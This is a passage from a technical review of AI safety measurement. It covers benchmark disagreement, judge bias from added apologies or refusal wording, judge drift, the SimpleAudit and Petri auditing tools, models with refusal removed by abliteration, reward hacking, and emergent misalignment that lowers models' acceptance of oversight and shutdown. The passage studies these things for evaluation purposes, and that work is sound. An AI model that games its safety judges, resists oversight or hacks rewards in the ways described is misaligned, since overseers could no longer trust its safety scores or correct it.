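Even among ordinary models, a general tendency to refuse could raise every correlation in the table, because a model that refuses readily looks safe on fraud, malware and adult content alike. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that one shared factor dominated refusals of quite different harmful requests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covered 134 models and eight safety benchmarks, needed three factors, and a single one explained only 47% of the variance. One of the three was strictness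 in refusing, with three benchmarks of harmful requests at one end and a benchmark that penalizes needless refusals at the other.

A general tendency to refuse is a real trait, so it isn't a fault in the benchmarks. The matrix could help separate it from the effects of method because Campbell and Fiske's second requirement involves different traits measured by different methods. If fraud scores on one benchmark correlated at about 0.8 with malware scores on another, a general tendency would be the likely reason. A much lower correlation would suggest that each benchmark's prompts and scorer were making its categories look alike. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compare different categories only within the same benchmark.

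The matrix also lacks reliabilities, which Campbell and Fiske put on the diagonal. Estimating them would have taken at least two answers per prompt. Without them, the low correlation for privacy could in principle come from noisy scores, perhaps because a category has few prompts.

Noise and a general tendency to refuse probably don't fully explain these correlations. Privacy correlates 0.685 with other categories in the same benchmark, and most of those categories correlate about 0.8 with themselves across benchmarks. If privacy scores were only noisy measures of the general tendency, privacy scores from two benchmarks should correlate about 0.685²/0.8, or 0.59, but they correlate 0.29. The same calculation gives 0.72 for political campaigning, and the actual correlation is 0.37. Thirteen models are too few to make either gap certain, but three categories correlate less than this calculation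 predicts.

A more likely explanation is that the benchmarks use the same label for different things. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by name and warn that prompts under the same name may not test the same thing. Among the prompts that divided the scorers most, some ask how data breaches expose private information, others how a person might react to having their travel history collected without consent, and others how "I could" get someone's personal details by phone. A model might reasonably answer the second kind and refuse the third. Scorers also differed on whether explaining how something harmful works is itself unsafe.

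*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar analysis on a larger scale, with 53 models and 48 usable benchmarks. Benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning agreed well with one another. Benchmarks that shared a safety label, such as refusal or bias, often agreed weakly or not at all. Desai and colleagues could cross trait and method properly for bias, because several benchmarks measure both racial and gender bias. Racial and gender bias scores from the same benchmark correlated more strongly than gender bias scores from different benchmarks.

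The scoring method also mattered. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, using a language model as judge predicted which ones would rank models similarly, and measuring the same concept did not improve the prediction. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal benchmarks scored by a judge. Desai and colleagues caution that benchmarks of the same concept may agree weakly because the concept has several dimensions. They also note that they did not control for general ability, which could raise correlations between unrelated benchmarks.

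### Style and wording in safety judges

Judges can respond to features of an answer unrelated to its safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 language models as safety judges, using answers to 576 prompts about subjects such as misinformation and self-harm. In one experiment, the judge saw an answer next to a copy that was identical except for an opening apology for being unable to respond, so the correct verdict was a tie.

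Most judges preferred the copy with the apology. GPT-4 Turbo chose it over the original by a margin of 97 percentage points. Command R favored the original by 49 points, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite this experiment for the claim that an apology can shift preferences by up to 98%. That figure comes from pairs that were otherwise identical, where even a slight preference can decide every verdict. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared two different models and added the apology to all of one model's answers, that model's win rate changed by at most 15 points.

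Fifteen points is still enough to mislead an evaluator. If an update made a model apologize before giving the same harmful instructions, such a judge would rate the updated model as safer. Length had much less influence. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a model lengthen answers without changing their meaning, no judge's win rates moved by more than 2.5 points. Length distorts embedding scores, but these results give little reason to expect it to distort safety verdicts in a similar way.

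Judges that agreed with human raters could still be swayed by style. GPT-4 Turbo and other large judges agreed with human raters more often than small ones did, yet several were among the most sensitive to apologies. If most of the safe answers in a validation set contain an apology, a judge that only detects apologies will agree closely with human raters. The 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Style Over Substance* that adding text around an unchanged answer barely affected most of eight automatic judges but shifted a few well beyond their noise floors.

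The wording of the judge's instructions can matter even more. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of a judging prompt, all with the same definition of harm, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the same answers with each one. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 points. Changes in surface wording alone accounted for most of the variation, shifting the rate by up to 20.1 points.

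As in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's rankings, the models at the top and bottom kept their places, and the changes were in the middle. DeepSeek V3 ranked least safe under every version of the prompt, while GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often changed places. Verdicts on copyright requests varied by far the most, with a range of 39.6 points, and verdicts on harassment didn't change at all. Larsen's flips were also concentrated in copyright requests, so part of the apparent instability there may come from judges having no clear standard for such answers. Zhang had no human labels and can't say which version is most accurate.

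### How far a safety score generalizes

A correlation matrix compares measures two at a time. Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed in the 1960s and 1970s, asks instead how well an average over several measures would hold up if someone replaced those measures with others of the same kind. It splits the variation in scores into a part that belongs to the models and parts that arise because particular models do unusually well or badly under particular conditions. The generalizability coefficient is the models' share:

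$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

$\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ is the condition-specific variation that remains after averaging. With a coefficient near 1, new benchmarks would rank the models in much the same order, while a coefficient near 0 makes the average almost useless for predicting how they would do on other benchmarks.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) applied this to six leading models on four benchmarks. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user's opinions, and a mix of harmful requests and harmless ones that models tend to refuse. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times and combine the results. The coefficient was 0.251. The underlying variances imply that the models' true averages had a standard deviation of about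 2.6 percentage points, while the error in each average was about 4.5 points. The largest source of random variation, at 58.8%, was that different models did well on different benchmarks.

The 95% interval runs from 0.000 to 0.879, so the average could be worthless or very good. This calculation left out one of the six models because it lacked results for one benchmark, but a second analysis that included all six gave an equally wide interval. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite Gringras for "near-zero" generalizability, but the October 2026 version of that paper reports a coefficient of 0.00 only for the data before exclusions. Gringras draws the narrower conclusion that nobody should base a decision to release a model on a single composite safety score. More measurement would help only slowly, since the projected coefficient is still 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds.

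The four benchmarks measure different properties, so a low coefficient would not mean that they are bad. A model can be truthful and still flatter its users. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's benchmarks are supposed to measure the same property, so disagreement among them is harder to justify. Khan and Hadfield-Menell also included models with refusal removed, which widens the range of models and makes agreement easy, whereas leading commercial models have such similar averages that small errors can reorder them.

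Gringras also compared two formats for the same questions. Models scored 19.6 points higher on resisting flattery when they wrote their own answers than when they chose from a list. GPT-5.2 ranked first in the multiple-choice version and Claude Opus 4.6 in the open-ended one. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a judge graded the open-ended ones, so the gap could come from the format, the scoring or both.

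### When the scorer changes between two readings

If an evaluator had graded the answers to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts with HarmEval's scorer in March and JailbreakBench's in June, the average unsafe rate would have fallen from 35% to 12% even with identical answers. The evaluator could then have reported a large gain in safety.

Few evaluators would directly compare scores from different benchmarks, but a change of judge is easier to miss. Many judges are commercial models that the provider may update or withdraw. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) measured the effect of such updates by having successive versions of three open models grade the same research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by a third of a standard deviation. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different justification for each.

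These failures need different remedies. If a new judge is simply more lenient, an evaluator can adjust the old scores to match. If it ranks answers differently, no adjustment will work, and the new judge has to grade the old answers again. A judge that gives everything the same score, as Mistral's did and the ForbiddenQuestions scorer nearly does, is useless for detecting drift.

Simple programs can cause the same problem. In one of Gringras's side experiments, software that looked for the letter of the chosen answer sometimes mistook the pronoun "I" for that letter, which inflated the gap between two scaffolds to 48 points. Fixing the error reduced the gap to 15. If the fix had come between two test dates, the change in scores would have looked like drift, as the backquotes in GPT-4's code did.

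The most direct safeguard is to keep the old answers and regrade them alongside the new ones with the same scorer. Gringras did something similar when rerunning the judge to fill in missing grades. The judge gave the same label to 98.3% of 10,870 answers it had already graded, so a change in the judge could have moved the overall rate on those answers by at most 1.7 points.

For continuous monitoring, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the current judge regrade a fixed set of human-labeled answers at regular intervals. Changes in the monitored model cannot alter those answers, so a growing gap between the judge's grades and the human labels must come from the judge. When Li replaced one Gemini judge with another, the method attributed the drift to the judge alone in all 60 runs. However, a fixed set can reveal only changes in the judge that affect how it grades those answers. A new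 judge might grade them as the old one did but differ on answers in a style that appeared later.

Even an unchanged judge can distort the size of a change. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested a prompt meant to curb unsafe overconfidence in medical answers. The prompt lowered the unsafe rate by 24.7 points according to one judge and by 13.1 points according to another that graded the same answers, though each judge applied its own standard throughout.

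Human graders drift as well. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They kept only pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of votes rating both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, including among people who appeared to be repeat voters. The rise remained after controls for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts. Some users who thought GPT-4 was getting worse in 2023 may have been raising their standards.

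The voters' choices between two answers were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. This is a reason to have a grader compare old and new answers side by side instead of comparing grades from different dates. But when language models were the judges in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's tests, changing which answer came first moved win rates by up to 29 points. An evaluator can offset this by showing every pair in both orders, but that doesn't correct any bias from an apology that appears only in the newer version's answer.

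## Telling safe models from models with refusal removed

A Norwegian health service comparing the safety of two language models has no Norwegian safety benchmark to use. NorEval, a collection of 24 Norwegian test datasets, does not test safety. In *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, researcher Sushant Gautam describes technology companies' safety tests as "almost always English-first". In May 2026, Gautam and colleagues at Simula published a study of SimpleAudit, a tool that scores models without labeled answers.

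The researchers had no labels, so they couldn't check the scores against correct answers. Instead, they used a known-groups design, testing whether the scores separate ordinary models from abliterated ones, which have been modified to no longer refuse requests.

SimpleAudit uses three language models. The auditor receives a short description of a situation and plays the user for five turns, adapting each message to the previous answer. The target is the model under test. The judge reads the conversation and grades it by the severity of any problems, from a pass to a critical failure. The software converts these grades to a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer.

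Because the auditor improvises, two runs of the same scenario are different conversations. The auditor therefore adds measurement error, as the judge does.

Gautam and colleagues require three things of a score:

1. It responds to a known contrast, so ordinary models score higher than their abliterated versions.
2. It varies mainly with the target, and less with the choice of auditor or judge.
3. It settles to a steady value over repeated runs.

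### Safe runs against abliterated runs

The experiment covered three Qwen3.5 models, with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, and an abliterated version of each, meaning one with refusal removed. The 35-billion model and a 122-billion model from the same family took turns as auditor and judge. Each combination included ten runs of the ordinary target and ten of the abliterated one.

The measure of separation is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen safe run scores higher than a randomly chosen abliterated run. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation. Ten runs of each kind form 100 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.98 means the safe run scored higher in 98 of them, counting each tie as half.

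| Judge | Auditor | 4B target | 9B target | 35B target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B | 35B | 0.97 | 0.995 | 1.00 |
| 35B | 122B | 0.89 | 0.905 | 0.995 |
| 122B | 35B | 0.955 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 122B | 122B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The scores separate the groups very well, but Gautam and colleagues overstate the certainty by giving several of the perfect results a 95% interval from 1.00 to 1.00. They computed the intervals by resampling the observed runs, and resampling two groups that don't overlap can never produce an overlap. If the scores followed bell curves, about one in 20 such comparisons would show complete separation even with a true AUROC of 0.90.

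With the 35B judge, the stronger auditor separated ordinary models from abliterated ones less well at every size. It pressed the ordinary models harder and lowered their scores, while the abliterated models were already near the bottom of the scale. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the ordinary models' scores fell into a narrow band that hid the differences between them. An evaluator who switched to a stronger auditor between two test dates would therefore see safety scores fall even if the target had not changed.

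### How much the auditor and judge matter

For the second requirement, Gautam and colleagues calculated partial eta squared, which compares the variation due to one factor with the variation that no factor explains:

$$\eta^2_p = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{factor}} + SS_{\text{residual}}}$$

Here $SS$ is a sum of squares, a measure of variation.

| Factor | Ordinary and abliterated targets | Ordinary targets only |
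|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Auditor | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Judge | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The columns add up to more than 1 because each value's denominator leaves out the variation due to the other two factors. The first column implies that the target accounts for roughly 38% of the total variation, the auditor for 14% and the judge for 12%, with 36% unexplained. These shares are approximate because the study didn't test every target with every auditor and judge.

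The second column is more relevant to drift, since someone monitoring a model usually compares two ordinary versions of it. By the same calculation, the target accounts for about 50% of the variation among ordinary models, and the auditor and judge together account for about 41%. These targets ranged from 4 to 35 billion parameters. Two successive versions of one model would usually differ much less, so the target's share would be smaller and the choice of auditor and judge would matter more by comparison.

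Gautam and colleagues argue that most of the judge's effect cancels when the same judge grades both models. Kaplan makes a similar argument about constant biases. Gautam and colleagues treat a score as valid only for a fixed combination of scenarios, grading rules, auditor, judge, sampling settings and number of runs.

### What ten runs settle

To test the third requirement, they used the average score over ten runs as a reference and measured how far scores from smaller subsets of those runs differed from it. The average error for a scenario's score dropped from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine.

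Most of that drop is arithmetic. The reference contains the very runs under test, so nine of the ten runs must give nearly the same average as all ten. If the runs are independent and have standard deviation $\sigma$, the typical gap between the average of $k$ runs and the average of all ten is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}-\frac{1}{10}}$$

The reported error is exactly nine times larger for one run than for nine (8.3 versus 0.92), but a very noisy score would show the same ninefold drop. The distance between the ten-run average and the average over unlimited runs is more useful. Estimated from the same data, it is about 2.8 points per scenario, three times the reported error of 0.92.

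Scores averaged over many scenarios are steadier. Across all 36 Norwegian scenarios, the overall score of one 27-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of 5.0 points between runs. With ten runs before an update and ten after, an evaluator would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points and would often miss smaller changes. More runs would reduce this noise, but not the data noise from the choice of scenarios.

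### A score that depends on the model but not on its safety

Gautam and colleagues then applied the same requirements to Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic designed to find worrying conversations for people to review. Petri also has an auditor, a target and a judge, but its auditor can simulate software tools and rewind a conversation to try another approach. Its judge scores 38 dimensions from 1 to 10. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version as a collaboration with the red team of the UK's AI Security Institute.

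The study used the version of Petri that Anthropic released in January 2026 and described in *Petri 2.0* (2026). The table compares two of Petri's dimensions. The AUROC values are from runs with the 122B model as both auditor and judge, while the target's partial eta squared covers several auditors and judges.

| Petri dimension | Partial eta squared, target | AUROC, 4B | AUROC, 9B | AUROC, 35B |
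|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bizarre behavior | about 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Bizarre behavior failed to separate ordinary from abliterated models at two of the three sizes, although it looks like the better score on the second requirement. Its target effect is more than twice as large, and its auditor and judge effects are below 0.03. It also stabilized over ten runs, as every Petri dimension did. The 0.39 for the 9B models would mean that the abliterated model tended to behave less bizarrely than the ordinary one, but its 95% interval, 0.18 to 0.64, includes chance.

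Scores for bizarre behavior differed between target models because the models differed in size. An evaluator who checked only that the scores were repeatable and depended on the model would have judged them excellent, and could then have mistaken a change in capability for a change in safety.

The dimension may be working properly, but using it as a safety score would be a mistake. Petri's *Scorer* documentation defines it as taking conversations in bizarre directions on the model's own initiative, and there is no obvious reason why removing refusals would cause that.

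The "concerning" dimension, which Petri's documentation defines as doing something "concretely concerning or dangerous", has a related weakness. Its scores separated the groups almost perfectly under every auditor and judge that Gautam and colleagues considered reliable. But they also changed with model size, so a rise after an update could come from lower capability or from weaker refusals. Three narrower dimensions, including cooperation with human misuse, responded to abliteration but much less to size, so they would be better for tracking refusal.

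Most of the 38 dimensions were of little use for comparing these models. Thirteen never registered anything, eight registered something in fewer than 5% of conversations, and three registered more often but varied too little with either abliteration or model size.

### What the auditor knows

SimpleAudit's variance analysis compared auditor models but not the effect of giving the same auditor different background material. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested this effect with Petri in *Audit tools of the trade*. They studied reward hacking, which in their tests meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. They ran 20 audits per condition for each of four auditor-target pairs and averaged the scores of three judges.

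When the auditor could read transcripts of the target on a related benchmark, reward-hacking scores rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10. Giving the auditor only the benchmark's abstract produced most of that rise, so it had probably learned how to provoke the behavior but little about that particular target. Other researchers had found that giving the auditor an unrelated codebase for inspiration makes tests more realistic. Here, doing so lowered scores from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another.

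The target models were the same throughout, so an evaluator who changed the auditor's material between two dates could have reported a large drift in either direction. However, Slater and colleagues found no consistent change in scores for sycophancy or compliance with harmful instructions, and the rise from transcripts did not recur when they framed reward hacking differently.

Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises Petri users to compare differences between runs instead of absolute scores, and to keep the grading rules fixed. It also tells them to check first whether the auditor set up a coherent scenario, because if it didn't, the target's scores reflect noise. Slater and colleagues' results are a reason to keep the auditor's instructions and background material fixed as well.

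### Groups at the extremes

An ordinary model that usually refuses dangerous requests and a version that almost never does differ in refusal about as much as two models can. AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so it would be 1.00 whether the groups were 5 points apart or 50. A perfect AUROC therefore doesn't show that SimpleAudit could detect a smaller change, such as an update that raised compliance with dangerous requests from 2% to 5%.

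Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. A test looks more accurate when it is evaluated only on very sick and very healthy people, because the doubtful cases in between are missing. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a review of 184 studies in which those that recruited patients and healthy people separately tended to overestimate performance threefold.

A test's accuracy can also depend on the strength of the condition it is meant to detect. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes a laboratory test of police methods for recognizing drug users. Examiners were less accurate at lower doses for every drug tested at more than one dose. The equivalent of testing several doses for language models is testing a series of models that differ by known, graded amounts.

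Anthropic used more varied groups to test Bloom, a companion to Petri that measures one behavior at a time. Its researchers instructed Claude models to show ten different quirks, such as flattery or defending objects, and compared each with an ordinary Claude model. Bloom separated the two in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, a manual review found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one, so Bloom was right not to separate them. The strength of a known-groups test therefore depends on the evidence that the groups differ.

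Testing ten quirks gives better evidence than testing one, but some of the quirks were extreme. For example, the model instructed to flatter users did so in nearly every conversation. Each quirky model was also compared only with an ordinary model, so the flattery score might respond to any odd behavior, not just flattery. Running all ten evaluations on all ten quirky models would test this, because the flattery score should be high only for the model that flatters.

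### Safety or the style of refusal

A program that counted stock refusal phrases in the target's answers would probably meet all three of SimpleAudit's requirements, even though it couldn't tell a dangerous answer from a harmless one. Ordinary models would score high and abliterated models low. With no judge involved, most of the variation would probably come from the target, and the average would settle over ten runs like any other.

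One of the judges Zhou and colleagues tested, a phrase-matching program, labeled every genuine refusal unsafe when they added one compliant-sounding sentence to it. Some language-model judges have a milder form of the same weakness. Adding refusal wording to unchanged harmful answers reversed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts but only 0.4% of a Claude model's. Telling GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and grade only the harmful content cut its reversal rate to 1.7%. Gautam and colleagues used other judges, so these rates don't apply to their study, but their comparison couldn't have revealed such a weakness in those judges.

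Abliteration can also change how a model writes when there is nothing to refuse. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) gave ordinary and abliterated versions of two models the same stock-market reports and asked them whether each share would rise or fall. No model refused in any of the 21,600 decisions.

| Effect of abliteration | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
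| Length of the model's one-sentence criticism of its own decision | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of that criticism | 3.7 to 2.7 | 3.5 to 1.3 |

A judge that associates caution with safety might therefore prefer the ordinary model even on a harmless topic. The added length is small, but over several turns it could also affect a length-sensitive score. Fafuła tested different models from those in the SimpleAudit study, and the change in stated confidence went in opposite directions in the two families, so other abliterated models may have different side effects.

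Gautam and colleagues write that the safe or abliterated label is the only systematic difference between their groups. Another reason to doubt this is that different publishers compressed the ordinary and abliterated models, though to the same nominal precision. Fafuła abandoned an early comparison because different software had compressed the two versions, and a cleaner test overturned its main finding. Compression is unlikely to explain the complete separation that SimpleAudit found, but it could affect a comparison of more similar models.

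A better test would use scenarios in which the safe answer is to help. If a user describes the symptoms of a stroke, a safe model urges them to call an ambulance, while a model that apologizes and declines to discuss medical matters is dangerous. A score based on refusal wording would wrongly rank the refusal as safer.

### Ten runs of one pair

The ten runs in each comparison use the same two models, so they show how reliably SimpleAudit separates those two, but not how often it would separate other pairs. The sample for estimating that rate is three pairs, one for each model size. If SimpleAudit separated all of three randomly chosen pairs, its true success rate across pairs could still be as low as 37% at one-sided 95% confidence.

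The three pairs aren't a random sample either. All are Qwen3.5 models, the abliterated versions come from one publisher, and the auditors and judges in the table of AUROC values are also Qwen3.5 models. Testing ten pairs from several developers once each would be better evidence of whether the method generalizes than testing one pair ten times, though evaluators would still need repeated runs to estimate the noise within each pair.

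### From a test of the score to a choice of model

Gautam and colleagues call their requirements "necessary but not sufficient" for claims about a deployment. Local experts still have to decide whether the scenarios cover the risks that matter. Abliteration tests only differences in refusal, not other safety failures such as recommending the wrong dose of a medicine.

Gautam and colleagues also didn't calibrate the scores against human judgment. They checked the smaller judges by comparing their grades with GPT-5's, which measures agreement between models. In a funding proposal on Manifund, the SimpleAudit team calls it "genuinely plausible" that language-model judges, especially cheap local ones, agree poorly with people about how severe problems are in long conversations.

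Gautam and colleagues also used SimpleAudit to compare Borealis, a Norwegian model, with Google's Gemma 3. Borealis scored higher overall at all four sizes, though its lead at the smallest size was within the noise. At 27 billion parameters, it scored 43.7 and Gemma 37.6. At 4 billion parameters, Borealis led by 24.0 points on healthcare scenarios but only 4.1 on language scenarios. Its critical failure rate on language scenarios was 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points higher than Gemma's at three of the four sizes. The reported percentages imply 80 conversations per model in that category, so those gaps amount to two or three conversations each and could easily be chance.

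## Fine-tuning models with known doses of harmful advice

The SimpleAudit study compared only ordinary and abliterated models, but Kaplan tested models that had changed by graded amounts. Each was fine-tuned on medical advice with a different share of harmful answers.

The method relies on a side effect of fine-tuning that Jan Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment in 2025. They reported that GPT-4o, after training on insecure code, also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Training on harmful medical advice might therefore also change how a model answers questions about its own power or about being shut down.

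### Stems, models and doses

Kaplan's test is built from stems, each a question written to reveal one tendency, such as whether a model would accept being stopped by its operator. A separate language model wrote six paraphrases of each stem about self-interest or oversight.

| Questions | Number | Aligned answer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 30 stems, 180 paraphrases | Declines resources, access or autonomy beyond what the task needs |
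| Oversight | 30 stems, 180 paraphrases | Accepts being stopped or modified |
| Harmful requests | 35 requests from HarmBench, no paraphrases | Refuses |

A judge, Llama 3.3 70B, labels each answer. The drift score is the difference, in percentage points, between two models' shares of aligned answers. A negative score means the changed model gives aligned answers less often.

Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight after a preliminary run that covered seven tendencies. In that run, fully harmful training lowered self-interest by about 18 points, but an overall score would not have shown this because the average across all seven fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise. Choosing the tendencies that moved most tends to select results exaggerated by chance, so Kaplan wrote new stems for the main study. In that study, self-interest fell by 12 points.

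The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, has an optional mode in which it writes out its reasoning before answering, while the other, Llama 3.1 8B, has no such mode. Every training set contained the same 6,000 medical questions, and the dose is the share of them paired with a subtly harmful answer instead of a correct one. Kaplan trained Qwen at 11 doses from 0% to 100% and Llama at 0%, 75%, 90% and 100%. Each model's fine-tunes all received the same amount of training, and each larger dose included all the harmful answers from the smaller ones.

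The baseline is the 0% model, which was trained only on correct advice, because even harmless fine-tuning can change a model. After training on correct advice, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell 19 points, and the rate for Qwen with reasoning off fell 31 points. Comparing the harmful fine-tunes with the original models would have included those drops in the measured effect of the harmful advice. Wang and colleagues' results also support this baseline, since GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice but not after training on good advice in the same subjects.

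By contrast, a company that fine-tunes a model for its own use needs to know how much the finished model differs from the original. A 31-point drop in refusals matters to it whatever the cause. Kaplan recommends testing the original model as well.

### Comparing each model with itself

For the null test, Kaplan had 40 arms, each a model with a particular training history and settings, answer every question twice. On self-interest, the two samples from one arm typically differed by about 3 points, but the differences averaged only 0.6. If 3 points is roughly their standard deviation, an average of 40 has a standard error of about 0.5, so chance could easily produce 0.6. The 95% interval excluded zero for 2 of the 40 arms on self-interest, which is the number expected by chance, for one arm on oversight, and for none on harmful requests.

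Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, explains why this test should give zero with any judge. The two samples are interchangeable, so even a biased judge can't systematically favor one. The test therefore checks whether the stated intervals are wide enough, but it can't validate the judge. With 40 arms the check is rough, because 2 false alarms are compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 17%. Across all three sets of questions, there were 3 false alarms in 120 comparisons, which lowers the upper limit to about 7%.

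Even a score that never moves would pass a null simulation, so *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) ran null simulations and also checked that its tests recovered a planted effect of known size before running them on any model. Kaplan's study uses harmful doses for the same purpose, but in real models.

The earlier instrument, which measures how much quality a model loses when engineers make it cheaper to run, included another null condition that used speculative decoding. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or rejects them by a rule that leaves the full model's output probabilities unchanged. The judge should rate these outputs the same as ordinary ones, so a difference points to a fault in the experimental software. Kaplan found two faults this way during development.

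The drift study has no such condition, but Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen on more than one rented server. On a later server it scored 2.8 points lower on self-interest, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.6 points lower. The unchanged model therefore showed statistically significant drift. The gap shrank to 0.3 points when Kaplan excluded answers that took no position, so it may have come from how the judge labeled those answers. The null test compares two samples from one arm and doesn't cover differences between servers. Those differences matter here because the reasoning-on models with intermediate doses ran on different servers from their 0% baseline.

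### The smallest drift the test can detect

Kaplan divided the variability of six self-interest comparisons into three parts. The judge accounted for 2% to 16%, and the models' own randomness accounted for 73% to 96%. The remainder, up to 25%, arose because the models had really changed more on some questions than on others.

To measure how much noise the judge adds, Kaplan had it label the same 600 answers twice at temperature 0. The judge gave the same label both times for 98.5% of the answers. A perfectly repeatable judge would reduce the smallest detectable drift by at most about 8%, and adding six stems to the original 30 would reduce it by as much.

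Labeling the answers twice can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes both times. Kaplan found one such mistake by reading answers. When a model misunderstood a question, for example by taking it to be about the user's situation, the judge still put the answer into one of the categories. Excluding these answers removed 24% to 30% of Llama's paired answers and 10% to 17% of Qwen's with reasoning off. The main results held after the exclusion, but a judge that contributes 2% of the noise can still mislabel many answers.

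The minimum detectable drift is the smallest true change that the test would detect 80% of the time:

$$\delta_{\min} = (1.96 + 0.84)\times \mathrm{SE} = 2.8 \times \mathrm{SE}$$

Here $\mathrm{SE}$ is the standard error of the measured drift. A result is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true drift were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured value would fall short of that threshold half the time. If the true drift were another 0.84 standard errors from zero, it would be detected 80% of the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the general formula, which also accounts for the number of questions and the number of answers to each.

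The table gives Kaplan's minimum detectable drift in points for three comparisons.

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% dose against 0% | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% dose against 0% | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama, 0% dose against original | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

The same 30 self-interest stems measure drift much more precisely in Qwen with reasoning on than in Llama. Qwen starts out giving the aligned answer about 95% of the time and Llama about 63%, and yes-or-no answers vary most when both are about equally likely. Halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many stems. Kaplan would need about 140 stems to detect a 5-point drift in Llama.

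The test is least precise on harmful requests, which are the questions most directly about safety. It has only 35 of them, so it would probably not detect a drop in a model's refusal rate from 87% to 75%.

### Why 0.4% and 0.9% are hard to tell apart

Published rates of emergent misalignment in open models are often below 1%. Suppose a study reports that fine-tuning raised the rate from 0.4% to 0.9%. For two independent samples, the number of answers needed from each model is

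$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

With $p_1 = 0.004$ and $p_2 = 0.009$, this gives

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.003984 + 0.008919)}{0.000025} \approx 4{,}050$$

or about 4,000 answers per model, as Kaplan calculates. With 1,000 answers each, the study would expect about 4 misaligned answers from one model and 9 from the other. Chance alone often produces a gap that large, and the study would have less than a 30% chance of detecting the change.

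The formula assumes independent answers, and paraphrases of one stem don't provide them. A model that would take extra server access when asked in one wording will probably take it in the other five. In the extreme case, where the wording never mattered, 180 paraphrases would tell an evaluator no more about self-interest in general than the 30 stems do. If each stem has $m$ answers and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the variance of the average grows by the design effect:

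$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Kaplan collected 12 answers per stem from each arm, two for each paraphrase. The largest design effect was 3.0, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.18 between answers to the same stem. The 360 paired answers in that comparison gave about as much information as 120 independent ones. At the same design effect, telling 0.4% from 0.9% would take about 12,000 answers instead of 4,000.

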